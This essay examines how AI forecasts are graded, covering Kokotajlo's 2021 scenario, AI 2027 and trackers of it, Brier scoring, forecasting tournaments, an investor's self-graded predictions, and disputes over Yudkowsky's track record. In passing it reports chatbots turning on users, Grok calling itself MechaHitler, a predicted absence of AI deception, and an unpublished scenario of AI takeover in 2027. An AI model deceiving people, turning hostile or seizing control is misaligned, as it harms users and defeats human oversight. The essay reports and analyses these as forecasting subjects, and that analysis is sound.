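It mistakenly merged compound claims into one, moved a statement about China's plans for Taiwan from 2024 to 2030, and left out a safety prediction, that AIs in 2024 would not deceive people in any clever way. Predictions that something won't happen are easy to miss because there is no event to look up.

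The model was worse at marking. Its correctness marks for the 2022 and 2023 predictions differed from the grader's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. The yearly rows list 12 of the 19 predictions for those years as right, 5 as partly right and 2 as wrong. Giving all 19 the middle mark without reading them would have produced an average difference of 0.74, and marking them all right would have produced one of 0.47. If the model marked roughly the same items, it did no better than either of these methods.

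The model was at a disadvantage because it could not search the web and had no training data from after October 2023. Only one person graded the list, so it is also unclear how much of the gap came from the model's errors. Current models are far more capable, and people already use them for part of the work, as in the AI 2027 tracker described below.

### The chapters on 2025 and 2026

There doesn't seem to be a count like the one above for the last two chapters. Collier and Kokotajlo discussed them in early 2026 but did not grade them. The table lists some of the claims they discussed.

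| Claim | What they concluded | Problem for a grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025: AIs play the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts | An AI called Cicero did so in 2022 | It came three years early, and perhaps only worked because opponents didn't know it was an AI |
| 2025: Developers let AIs run longer instead of making them bigger | Right | How much bigger counts as bigger |
| 2025: A popular post on LessWrong turns out to be mostly AI-written | Neither remembers one | Nobody searched |
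| 2026: The age of the AI assistant has dawned | Right | No threshold |
| 2026: Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | Already billions, says Kokotajlo | True as a minimum, too low as an estimate |
| 2026: AI companions play video games with their users | Wrong, because processing the images costs too much | None |
| 2026: The internet splits into ideological territories | Mostly wrong | X, Bluesky and Truth Social fit a little |

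The chip predictions are harder to grade. Kokotajlo predicted that the shortage would ease in 2024 as new factories opened, and that a new shortage would start in 2026. According to Collier, nearly all the factories were delayed and the shortage got worse. If there is a shortage in 2026, the second prediction is right about the shortage but wrong about how it came about. The prediction about the agents of 2025 is hard to grade for the same reason. Kokotajlo foresaw that developers would combine language models with the training methods behind game-playing AIs, but he expected them to train the models on games. They used mathematics, coding and web research instead.

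Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, also grades the scenario and concludes that the technical forecasts held up while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. The 2025 grader had a similar impression, that specific technical claims were more accurate than claims about society. But all four misses that Nardo lists come from the same storyline about propaganda, censorship and persuasion, so they are closer to one mistake than to four. Nardo also leaves out a geopolitical forecast that Kokotajlo got right, the chip battle between China and the United States. Kokotajlo also wrote that AI would not yet have accelerated the world economy in 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found in October that there had been no large effect on GDP so far.

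Kokotajlo says his predictions about propaganda were basically wrong, but he isn't sure. Only the people who run the bot farms know how well the propaganda works, and they don't publish their findings. A grader could reasonably mark some of these predictions unresolved instead of wrong.

### How many people tried

Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then added that this was not literally true and listed three exceptions. Alexander had helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario and was introducing it to his readers, so he had a reason to praise the first one. The praise has some basis, since the essay came out more than a year before ChatGPT and a good half of its early claims were right. It's harder to say how surprised anyone should be that a scenario like this exists.

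Kokotajlo wrote his scenario for a workshop. His invitation, *Vignettes workshop* (2021), asked people to spend two days writing plausible histories of the future, criticising the implausible parts of one another's drafts, and revising them. According to *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), the research group AI Impacts held two small workshops of this kind and had no systematic way to select an unbiased set of scenarios. It published a subset of the results. Its wider list, *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021), is also incomplete and mixes workshop drafts with mainstream entertainment. So there is no complete list of the scenarios from which Kokotajlo's was drawn.

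Many of the other stories could never have competed on accuracy. Kokotajlo noted that those by Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, had no dates or numbers. The Future of Life Institute's 2022 world-building competition asked for a world in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) had existed for years and things had gone well, so entrants weren't trying to describe the likeliest future. *Timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022), one of the entries, met that requirement with a global safety project, and most of its timeline can't be checked yet.

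If each comparable scenario has a chance p of matching reality as well as Kokotajlo's did, and n people write one independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance p for one scenario | Attempts for a 50% chance of a match | Attempts for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 14 | 59 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

Two small workshops might have produced 20 scenarios. If the chance p that a scenario matches well by luck is 5%, one good match among 20 would be unsurprising, since the chance of at least one is 64%. If p is 0.1%, that chance is only 2%, and luck is a poor explanation. People at the same workshop also tend to share opinions, so 20 scenarios count as fewer than 20 independent attempts. Estimating p requires grading the other scenarios. Later ones such as *The next decades might be wild* (2022) and *What 2025 looks like* (2023)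 would be worth grading too.

Even if many people wrote scenarios, the one whose scenario matched events wasn't necessarily just lucky. If 5 of 100 writers are skilled and each has a 30% chance of a match, while the other 95 each have a 1% chance, then on average the skilled writers will produce 1.5 matches and the rest 0.95. A writer with a matching scenario therefore has about a 61% chance of being skilled. If only one of the 100 were skilled, that chance would fall to 23%. A match is strong evidence of skill in both cases, but how confident we should be that the writer is skilled also depends on how rare skill is.

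At least two newsletters linked to the scenario by 1 September 2021, within a month of its publication, so hindsight can't explain why they noticed it. This is some evidence that people didn't single out the scenario only because it came true, though hindsight may still explain why it is famous now.

People also remember only part of the scenario, because Kokotajlo never published the ending. In his unfinished draft, AI took over in 2027, and he expected a singularity, meaning runaway technological change, between then and 2029. He disclosed this at the end of 2022, after noticing that readers who thought such events were decades away agreed with the published part. The scorecards therefore omit his boldest predictions from 2021, which are still unresolved.

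### AI 2027, graded by its authors

Kokotajlo's second scenario, *AI 2027*, is a fairer test of his skill, because people had already picked him out as a forecaster to watch. It describes how AI agents improve until, in 2027, they automate AI research and superintelligence follows. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to make it as concrete and quantitative as possible.

AI Futures Project, the organisation Kokotajlo founded to write the scenario, graded the 2025 part in early 2026. For quantities, it estimated a pace. If something takes six months in the scenario and twelve in reality, it is moving at half the predicted pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65%. This figure comes from averaging within categories such as compute and revenue, then across them, which gives 58% to 66% depending on the method. Treating all 15 predictions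 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The organisation had a sensible reason for preferring the lower figure, which made its predictions look worse. Seven of the 15 were about compute, which it considers less informative than direct measures of what AI can do.

A scenario's grade depends as much on the baseline used for comparison as on the weight given to each prediction. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a coding task AIs can complete with 80% reliability. This length was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical trajectory from the scenario's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory originally graphed, which contained an error.

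The difference was even larger for "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up the companies' own AI research. The authors gave it a pace of 17%, which the newsletter Second Thoughts took to mean that uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level. Kokotajlo objected that uplift was rising about as fast as expected but from a lower start, because the team had since lowered its estimate of uplift at the scenario's beginning.

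As an invented example, suppose the scenario has uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.6 in a year. At the end of the year, the authors estimate that it is 1.35 and that it was only 1.1 at the start. Compared with the original start, uplift has risen by 0.05 instead of 0.30, which is 17% of the predicted rise. Compared with the revised start, it has risen by 0.25, or 83%. Only the first figure counts the authors' overestimate of the starting value against them, so a scorecard should show both.

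For the rest of the scenario, the authors checked the text sentence by sentence and found most of it on pace. They gave themselves little credit for a passage on how companies train models to follow written rules, since it was already true when they published it. They had predicted that the leading company would be 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but found the lead was more like 0 to 2 months. They had also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, in which chatbots turned on their users unprompted, but xAI's Grok later called itself MechaHitler. A footnote in the scenario had excluded cases where users provoked the behaviour, but users had only partly provoked Grok, so even a criterion fixed in advance did not settle whether the incident counted.

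By August 2026 the authors' estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, and they used a figure of about 75%. The rise may reflect changes to their list of predictions rather than faster AI progress. They had dropped the predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and compute in late 2025, and begun to estimate uplift separately for public and internal models. Their biggest error was about public attention to AI. They wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey question to measure it, and Kokotajlo suggested that it might have been better to leave the category out, since public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves. That may be true, but removing or redefining a prediction after it has failed tends to raise the score. Reporting results for both the old and new lists would have shown how much of the rise came from the changes.

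A pace also can't capture every kind of error. The authors predicted that China would bring its AI companies together in one project by mid-2026. That didn't happen, and it makes no sense to describe the miss as 75% of the predicted speed. A pace below 100% doesn't show that the authors were wrong about the speed of AI, either. Their single most likely year for AGI was 2027, but their medians were later. Astral Codex Ten told readers to think of the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, which would mean the authors thought things would probably go more slowly.

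### Three percentages from one table

An outsider in Hamburg who helps businesses adopt AI has tracked 53 predictions from AI 2027 since soon after it came out. AI agents gather the evidence, now weekly, and the maintainer approves every status change by hand. The results after about a year were as follows.

| Status | Predictions |
| --- | --- |
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
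| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

Anyone who wants to quote a success rate from this table has at least three to choose from:

- 14 of 53, or 26%, is the share of all the predictions that had already come true. It was bound to be low, because much of the scenario is set in 2026 and later.
- 27 of 53, or 51%, is the share that were confirmed, ahead or on track. This is the maintainer's own figure. It counts a prediction about 2027 as a success if things seem to be heading that way, and it keeps the untestable ones in the denominator, where they lower the score.
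- 27 of 44, or 61%, is the same share among the predictions that anyone could test so far. It is the best of the three for judging how the scenario was doing at that point, though 13 of the successes were still provisional.

Also dropping the 13 "emerging" predictions would raise the figure to 87%, but these have some evidence and no clear verdict, so dropping them mostly removes the doubtful cases.

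The maintainer described the 51% as broadly in line with the authors' 65%, but the two figures measure different things. If every quantity in a scenario moved at 65% of the predicted pace, none of the predictions would come true on time. The tracker is also not fully independent, because the maintainer checks its verdicts against the authors' gradings where possible.

The tracker also counts a prediction as a success if it came true early. For example, the scenario has an AI turn out to be a formidable hacker in early 2027, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before that. Astral Codex Ten counted early fulfillment as an error when it listed Diplomacy among Kokotajlo's mistakes, because AI mastered the game sooner than he predicted. Both rules are defensible, but comparing the two scenarios' scores requires applying the same rule to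 both.

None of the tracker's six statuses means "wrong". AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. The deadline has passed, so the prediction failed, but the lowest status it can receive is "behind".

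## Scoring probability forecasts against a baseline

If a scenario gives no probabilities, a grader can only count its hits and misses, which don't show how sure the forecaster was. If it rains, someone who gave rain a 55% chance gets the same credit as someone who gave it 99%. A hit rate also depends on how easy the questions are. Anyone can predict each morning that no major earthquake will strike before evening and be right almost every day. To judge skill, a grader needs the stated probabilities and a baseline to compare them with.

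### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The Brier score measures how far each probability was from what happened. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

(p − y)²

Averaged over all questions, it runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (certain and wrong every time). Answering 50% to everything always earns 0.25.

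Suppose Anna and Ben answer the same ten yes-or-no questions. Anna assigns a 95% chance to her preferred answer every time and gets seven right. Ben assigns a 60% chance to his and gets six right.

| | Anna | Ben | Always 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers | 7 | 6 | – |
| Score for each right answer | 0.0025 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Score for each wrong answer | 0.9025 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Average Brier score | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

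Anna made more correct predictions than Ben but scored worse, and she would have scored better by answering 50% every time. Ben is perfectly calibrated but does only slightly better than a coin flip.

A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing nothing about which outcome is more likely. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 cardinals electing a pope from among themselves. Someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Someone who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else is worse calibrated, because one in five of the front-runners won instead of one in ten. But the second forecast is clearly more useful, and its Brier score is better (0.0085 against 0.0099).

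Both of those scores look far better than Ben's 0.24, but only because the answer to 99 of the 100 questions was no. A forecaster who always states the frequency b at which a type of event occurs can expect a score of b(1 − b). This is 0.25 for coin flips and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore not comparable, but a grader can compare how far each forecaster beat the baseline on the same questions.

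The best score in a large contest should also be discounted somewhat. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who had tried to maximise the chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each answer. If many questions depend on one election, a contestant can treat a particular result as certain and will score very well if it happens. Anyone who later looks only at the top of the table will miss the gamblers who lost. Testing the same people over several separate periods helps, because a gambler is unlikely to win every time.

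### Superforecasters and experts on AI

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier forecasting contests, and others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

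| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad in July 2025. On that question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84. Both are very poor, but the experts had thought the result almost four times as likely as the superforecasters had. If the four results were independent, the whole set would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. They weren't independent, though, since rapid progress in language models probably contributed to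 all four.

Experts don't necessarily forecast better in general. Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. In climate technology, experts also expected more progress than superforecasters did, but were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. In other AI contests, experts have even done worse than forecasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests on AI benchmarks that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, began in 2021. The forecasters underestimated progress, but experts underestimated it more.

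Superforecasters and experts in the tournament did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individually they failed to beat two simple baseline algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains this partly by the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favored the no-change algorithm. That algorithm would have done very poorly on the AI benchmarks. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, and there is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the one that extended the trend.

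The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on human extinction deserve more trust. So far it has found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and the risks they expect by 2100.

### Too high and too low about 2025

The errors were more mixed among people who follow AI closely. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI later compared the median answers with the outcomes.

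| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
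| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was too low on cybersecurity, computer use and revenue, and too high on programming and public concern. A forecast of no change would have been more accurate only on public concern. Almost everything grew that year, so this baseline was easy to beat, and a trend extrapolation would have been harder to beat. Epoch thinks the Cybench forecasts were too low partly because respondents didn't extrapolate from existing benchmark trends.

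Part of the revenue error came from the starting value. The survey's figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have turned $6.4 billion into about $22 billion. That is still well short of $30.4 billion, so the forecasters also underestimated growth.

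The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and partway through, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. These errors nearly cancelled out when the two groups were pooled. It would be fairer to score the groups separately, since they had different information.

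The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecast was above 50% for two of them, but the average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to conclude much from either result.

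For the seven questions in the table, respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. If they were well calibrated, about 80% of the ranges should have contained it. About 77% did over all seven questions, so overall calibration was decent. The share varied from 87% for SWE-bench Verified to 58% for revenue, where many respondents were far too confident.

### An investor grades its own predictions

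The annual State of AI Report describes its publisher, Air Street Capital, as a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Such a firm benefits from a reputation for foresight. The report's 69 graded predictions score 48% if only full hits count, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

Neither figure shows how well calibrated the firm was, because it published no probabilities. If it was 50% sure of each prediction, its strict hit rate of 48% means it was very well calibrated. If it was 80% sure of each, it was badly overconfident, and its Brier score would be 0.35.

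The firm argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of its predictions were about unlikely events. That is reasonable, and if outsiders had thought each event 10% likely, a hit rate of 48% would be superb. But at least four of the hits were predictions that little would change. For example, the firm predicted that global AI governance would make limited progress beyond voluntary commitments, and that Nvidia's challengers would not noticeably weaken its position. Someone who always predicted no change would have gotten those right too.

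Some of the grading is also generous. The full scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, includes these hits:

- Small image-recognition models would match the best accuracy of 2021 (90.88%) with a tenth of the parameters. The model cited as proof reached 89.53% with about a fifth.
- AIs would surpass human performance in large and rich game environments. The stated reason for the hit is that two systems made "progress in this direction".
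- An AI-generated song would enter the top 10 of the main American chart or Spotify's top hits of 2024. The evidence is an earlier song and one that reached number 27 in Germany.
- A large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. The firm later broadened this to "acquires or builds".

The original wording of the last prediction survives in a prediction market question, *Will a large AI company (e.g. OpenAI) acquire an inference-focused AI chip*, so outsiders can check the change. The change contradicts the firm's statement that it never edits a prediction after publication. Benaich (2023), in *State of AI Report 2023*, warns against "rounding a nearby event into a complete success", which fairly describes the first three. Regrading all four as partial hits lowers the strict score to 42% and the other to 54%. The drop is noticeable, but the overall record remains similar.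 Outsiders can regrade the predictions only because the firm publishes its reasons along with its verdicts.

State of AI Report's separate page, *The Calls We Got Right*, presents ten hits and one partial hit from the 69 predictions. This selection is harmless because the page gives the full totals near the top and links to all the misses. Without that context, the list would suggest an extraordinary forecaster. The firm has also published post-mortems on two of its failures.

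One of the 11 predictions is about safety. The firm predicted in 2022 that investors would put more than $100 million into "dedicated AI Alignment organisations" within a year. The prediction was graded correct because of money raised by Anthropic, which builds and sells frontier models as well as studying how to make them safe. A stricter grader might not have counted that money.

### Scoring before the deadline

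A forecast that something will happen by a deadline can come true early but can't fail until the deadline passes, and the reverse is true of a forecast that it won't happen. Suppose people make 100 forecasts that various things will happen by the end of the year, and 50 of these things do happen, spread evenly over the months. On 1 July, 25 forecasts have come true and none has failed. A grader who counts only the settled forecasts reports a success rate of 100%, and one who counts the open ones as failures reports 25%. If other people had forecast that each of the 100 things would not happen, all 25 of their settled forecasts would be wrong on 1 July, although half of their 100 forecasts would turn out to be right.

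Until its deadline passes, a forecast of little AI progress can be proved wrong but not right. Reviews done before then will tend to make fast progress look more surprising than it was.

A review in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) shows how much can still be unresolved a few months before a forecast's deadline. In January, the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra listed five tasks that she thought AIs had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. She reviewed all ten in August.

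| | Task at 80% | Verdict in August | Task at 20% | Verdict in August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Slay the Spire 2, as well as a top player | Not yet |
| Logistics | A child's birthday party | Unclear | A wedding with 100 guests | Not yet |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film | Close | A ten-minute film of festival standard | Not yet |
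| Game design | A simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | A much longer or better game | Not yet |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Done | A paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra gave the Pokémon prediction an 80% chance, so its Brier score is 0.04, which is good, even though she called it "falsified" because AIs had managed the task so early. The only large miss would be the mathematics paper, which she gave a 20% chance, if AIs are counted as having achieved it. Cotra at first thought they clearly had, since they had settled more than a dozen open questions. After readers objected that AIs couldn't write up their results well enough, she decided that they had done it "in spirit".

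Cotra's probabilities imply that AIs would complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of the year, or three by mid-August at an even pace. They had completed two, or four if the visual novel and the paper are included. By this count alone, progress was between a third slower and a third faster than she expected. Cotra concluded that it was 30% to 50% faster, but she also considered how close the unfinished tasks looked to completion. She may also have expected more completions late in the year, which would make four by August more impressive. She adds that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AIs.

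Her final average Brier score will be 0.22 if the visual novel and the paper count and AIs manage nothing else, or 0.10 if they also manage the party and the short film. If her probabilities were perfectly calibrated, her expected score would be 0.16.

The same bias affects collections of old questions. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one set used to test AI forecasters, and at least 10% in another, were included only because they had resolved early. For example, "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can resolve before 2036 only if the answer is yes. They recommend using only questions that a grader could have resolved by now, whatever the answer.

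Air Street had a similar problem with its prediction that opposition to data centres would sway some of the 2026 American elections. It published its verdict of "partial" on 8 October, before the November vote, so "unresolved" would have been more accurate.

### What to write down

A forecaster can prevent most of these disputes by recording five things at the start. Another of Cotra's January forecasts in Planned Obsolescence comes close to being an ideal example of such a record. It concerns METR's time horizon, which is the length of programming task that an AI can complete half the time. Length here means how long a human expert needs to do the task.

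| What to record | Cotra's forecast |
| --- | --- |
| Probability | Median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40 |
| Deadline | 11:59 pm Pacific time on 31 December 2026 |
| Resolution rule | The longest time horizon reported by then |
| Grader | METR |
| Baseline | Somewhat less than 20 hours if the trend since 2019 continued |

The resolution rule should include the exact question and the source of the answer. Cotra realized only afterwards that she had misread the 2025 revenue question as asking about the whole year's revenue instead of December's revenue multiplied by twelve. The rule should also cover what happens if the source disappears. Nobody could score the 2025 survey's fourth question about OpenAI's danger ratings, which covered persuasion, because OpenAI dropped the category. METR might have a similar problem because it was running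 out of tasks long enough to measure the newest models.

If possible, the grader should be someone other than the forecaster. For her ten tasks, Cotra said she would leave unclear cases to friends who understand AI well. That is better than deciding alone, though a sceptic might want a say in choosing the friends. The wording of a task can also change over time. The Slay the Spire task was to match "a top player" in January, but a top player "who's been playing for 50 hours" in August.

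Forecasters will change their minds before the deadline, and a good record keeps both forecasts with their dates. By early March, a new model had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecast was much too conservative, and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She had more information for this second forecast, but it shouldn't replace the first. If the second is right, her original median will have been far too low, but still closer than the trend.

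## Judging whether a person or a community has been right

Most people with influential opinions on AI risk have never recorded forecasts the way Cotra did, so their admirers and critics argue from essays, debates and old mailing-list posts. This material can help us decide how much to trust someone's present claims if it includes their wrong predictions and if the old claims were specific enough to be proven wrong. The old questions also have to resemble the new one. Someone who was right that AI would become important may still be wrong about how likely it is to kill everyone.

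A single correct prediction is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks. Suppose 100 people give their opinion of a new technology. Ten can tell which technologies will change the world, forty are enthusiasts who say this of every technology, and fifty are sceptics who never say it. If the technology does change the world, fifty people were right, but only ten of them have good judgement. To distinguish those ten from the enthusiasts, we need to know what both groups said about technologies that did not change the world.

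### Six examples against Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to develop and popularise the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. In 2022 he began to say publicly that it almost certainly would. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that people should give this estimate no more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel gave six examples of what he saw as overconfidence by Yudkowsky.

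| Subject | Yudkowsky's position, according to Garfinkel | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nanotechnology (1999) | It would arrive by 2010 and cause human extinction by default | Wrong |
| Early AI (2001) | His small team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
| Debate with the economist Robin Hanson (2008) | A small team with little computing power could build an AI that abruptly transforms the world | Unresolved, though AI has so far needed enormous computing power |
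| Early arguments for AI risk | They justified about a 50% chance of doom by the early 2010s | Unresolved |
| Coherence arguments (2016) | Theorems about rational choice strongly support the case for AI risk | Disputed |
| Admitting mistakes | He has not publicly taken his misses into account | Disputed |

Only the first two are predictions that clearly failed. The Hanson debate shows how hard it is to grade imprecise claims. Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", a program that a few people with deep insights would write and that would then improve itself. Hanson thought that computing power and data mattered more. Later commentators judged the debate against the same fourteen years of progress and disagreed about who was right. Garfinkel thinks Hanson was closer, and Paul Christiano mostly agrees, though he thinks Hanson's predicted dates for AI look bad. The writer Gwern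 thinks modern AI vindicates Yudkowsky, because a few dozen lines of general-purpose code now solve problems in many fields, where Hanson had expected many specialised systems.

The fourth and fifth examples depend on whether the reader finds Yudkowsky's arguments convincing. When a commenter also criticized Yudkowsky for being nearly certain about one interpretation of quantum mechanics, Christiano replied that this wasn't a track record claim, because nothing had happened since to test it. The same goes for coherence arguments, which try to show that a capable AI would act as if it were pursuing a consistent goal. Garfinkel later said he might drop this example.

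Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said a fuller review would surely give a more positive impression. He thought cherry-picking was normally bad, but hoped it was fair when judging someone who was already highly respected and often pointed to his own successes. He thought new members of the community knew about these successes but not the failures.

After the discussion, Garfinkel explained how he had found the examples. He had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists, and had come to think that a dramatic, overconfident belief guided every stage of Yudkowsky's career. He planned to say so and picked the first examples that came to mind. Then he realised they could easily be a biased sample. He didn't want to spend the time on a thorough accounting, so he dropped the claim that they were representative and labelled them cherry-picked. A reader commenting on Garfinkel's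 LessWrong link-post (2022) asked why he hadn't chosen the examples some other way if he knew they were cherry-picked.

### Which replies succeed

The label was honest, but readers still need the total number of predictions to work out an error rate. A list of six bad misses looks the same whether a forecaster made 12 predictions or 120, though the error rate is 50% in the first case and 5% in the second. Garfinkel also compared Yudkowsky with other researchers, whose misses he had not looked for. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was confident that he could write a more damning post about any other leading figure in effective altruism, a movement many of these readers belonged to. Garfinkel conceded that his post had not done enough to support its main conclusion.

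So the complaint about one-sidedness undermines Garfinkel's advice on whom to trust, but not the narrower claim that Yudkowsky's record is mixed, since a few serious misses are enough to establish that. The newsletter Future Matters broadly agreed with Garfinkel, though it found some of the objections to his method plausible. It suspected that a more systematic review would support him, which may be right but can't be confirmed until someone does that review.

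The safety researcher Richard Ngo added that people with cleaner records mostly haven't made any big claims, and that for anyone who breaks new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry". This is a good argument against counting only misses, since someone who says nothing will always have fewer, but it doesn't justify ignoring misses altogether.

Several readers thought that predictions from Yudkowsky's youth should count for little. He wrote most of the nanotechnology essay at 17 and last updated it at about 20. Habryka compared it to a high-school essay, and said that he himself had once believed any nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. Garfinkel answered that very few people that age found an organisation around such a belief and devote years of work to it. The old prediction also closely resembles the new one, since in both Yudkowsky was far more confident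 than others that an emerging technology would soon kill everyone.

I think Yudkowsky's age is a good reason to give the prediction less weight, but not to leave it out. His later disavowal of his early work is a worse reason. One commenter pointed out that if he gets to disavow his mistakes, so does everyone else. Evidence that he had learned from them would be more useful. Garfinkel had found essays about Yudkowsky's early errors, but thought they mainly explained why he had taken so long to worry about AI. Habryka read a later passage as a plain admission that Yudkowsky had been wrong about both AI timelines and nanotechnology. Yudkowsky has also written that he lost money betting that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, would improve more slowly than it did. The sixth example is therefore overstated. It also makes little sense to blame him for not retracting the disputed claims, since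 he still believes them.

Another objection was that a failed extinction forecast shouldn't count against the forecaster, because nobody would be left to give credit if it had come true. This would be literal survivorship bias, since a record of such forecasts can contain only misses and forecasts that are still open. But a miss is still evidence, as one reader's thought experiment illustrates. The reader imagined being tied up next to a friend who is 99% sure that a device in the room is a bomb with a 50% chance of exploding every minute. If the captive is equally sure at first, that confidence should fall to about 9% after ten minutes without an explosion. After twelve hours, the captive would have little reason to believe the friend's next warning, about a bomb in the light fixture.

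Perhaps the best defence of Yudkowsky is that most of his contemporaries did worse. According to Gwern, plenty of people in the 1990s, even on mailing lists full of futurists, assumed that any AI would automatically be friendly. Many people have since moved towards Yudkowsky's view, and the field of AI safety might not exist without him.

Garfinkel replied with an analogy to someone who, in 2020, gave a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their own estimates, but only to something much closer to zero. Their change of mind doesn't show that the forecaster was well calibrated. If everyone else had started at 2%, the 50% forecast would have the better expected Brier score only if the real risk was above 26%, the midpoint between the two. Similarly, Yudkowsky's early 2010s estimate of around a 50% chance of doom was closer to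 the truth than an estimate of 0% only if the real risk was above 25%, and people still disagree about whether it was.

Agreement within the field doesn't settle whether someone has been right. Some commenters cited Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, who had reached conclusions similar to Yudkowsky's, but one of them doubted that anyone could become head of MIRI without agreeing with Yudkowsky. A reader of the link-post suggested that researchers who disagree with Yudkowsky mostly don't bother to engage with him, which would make his support look broader than it is.

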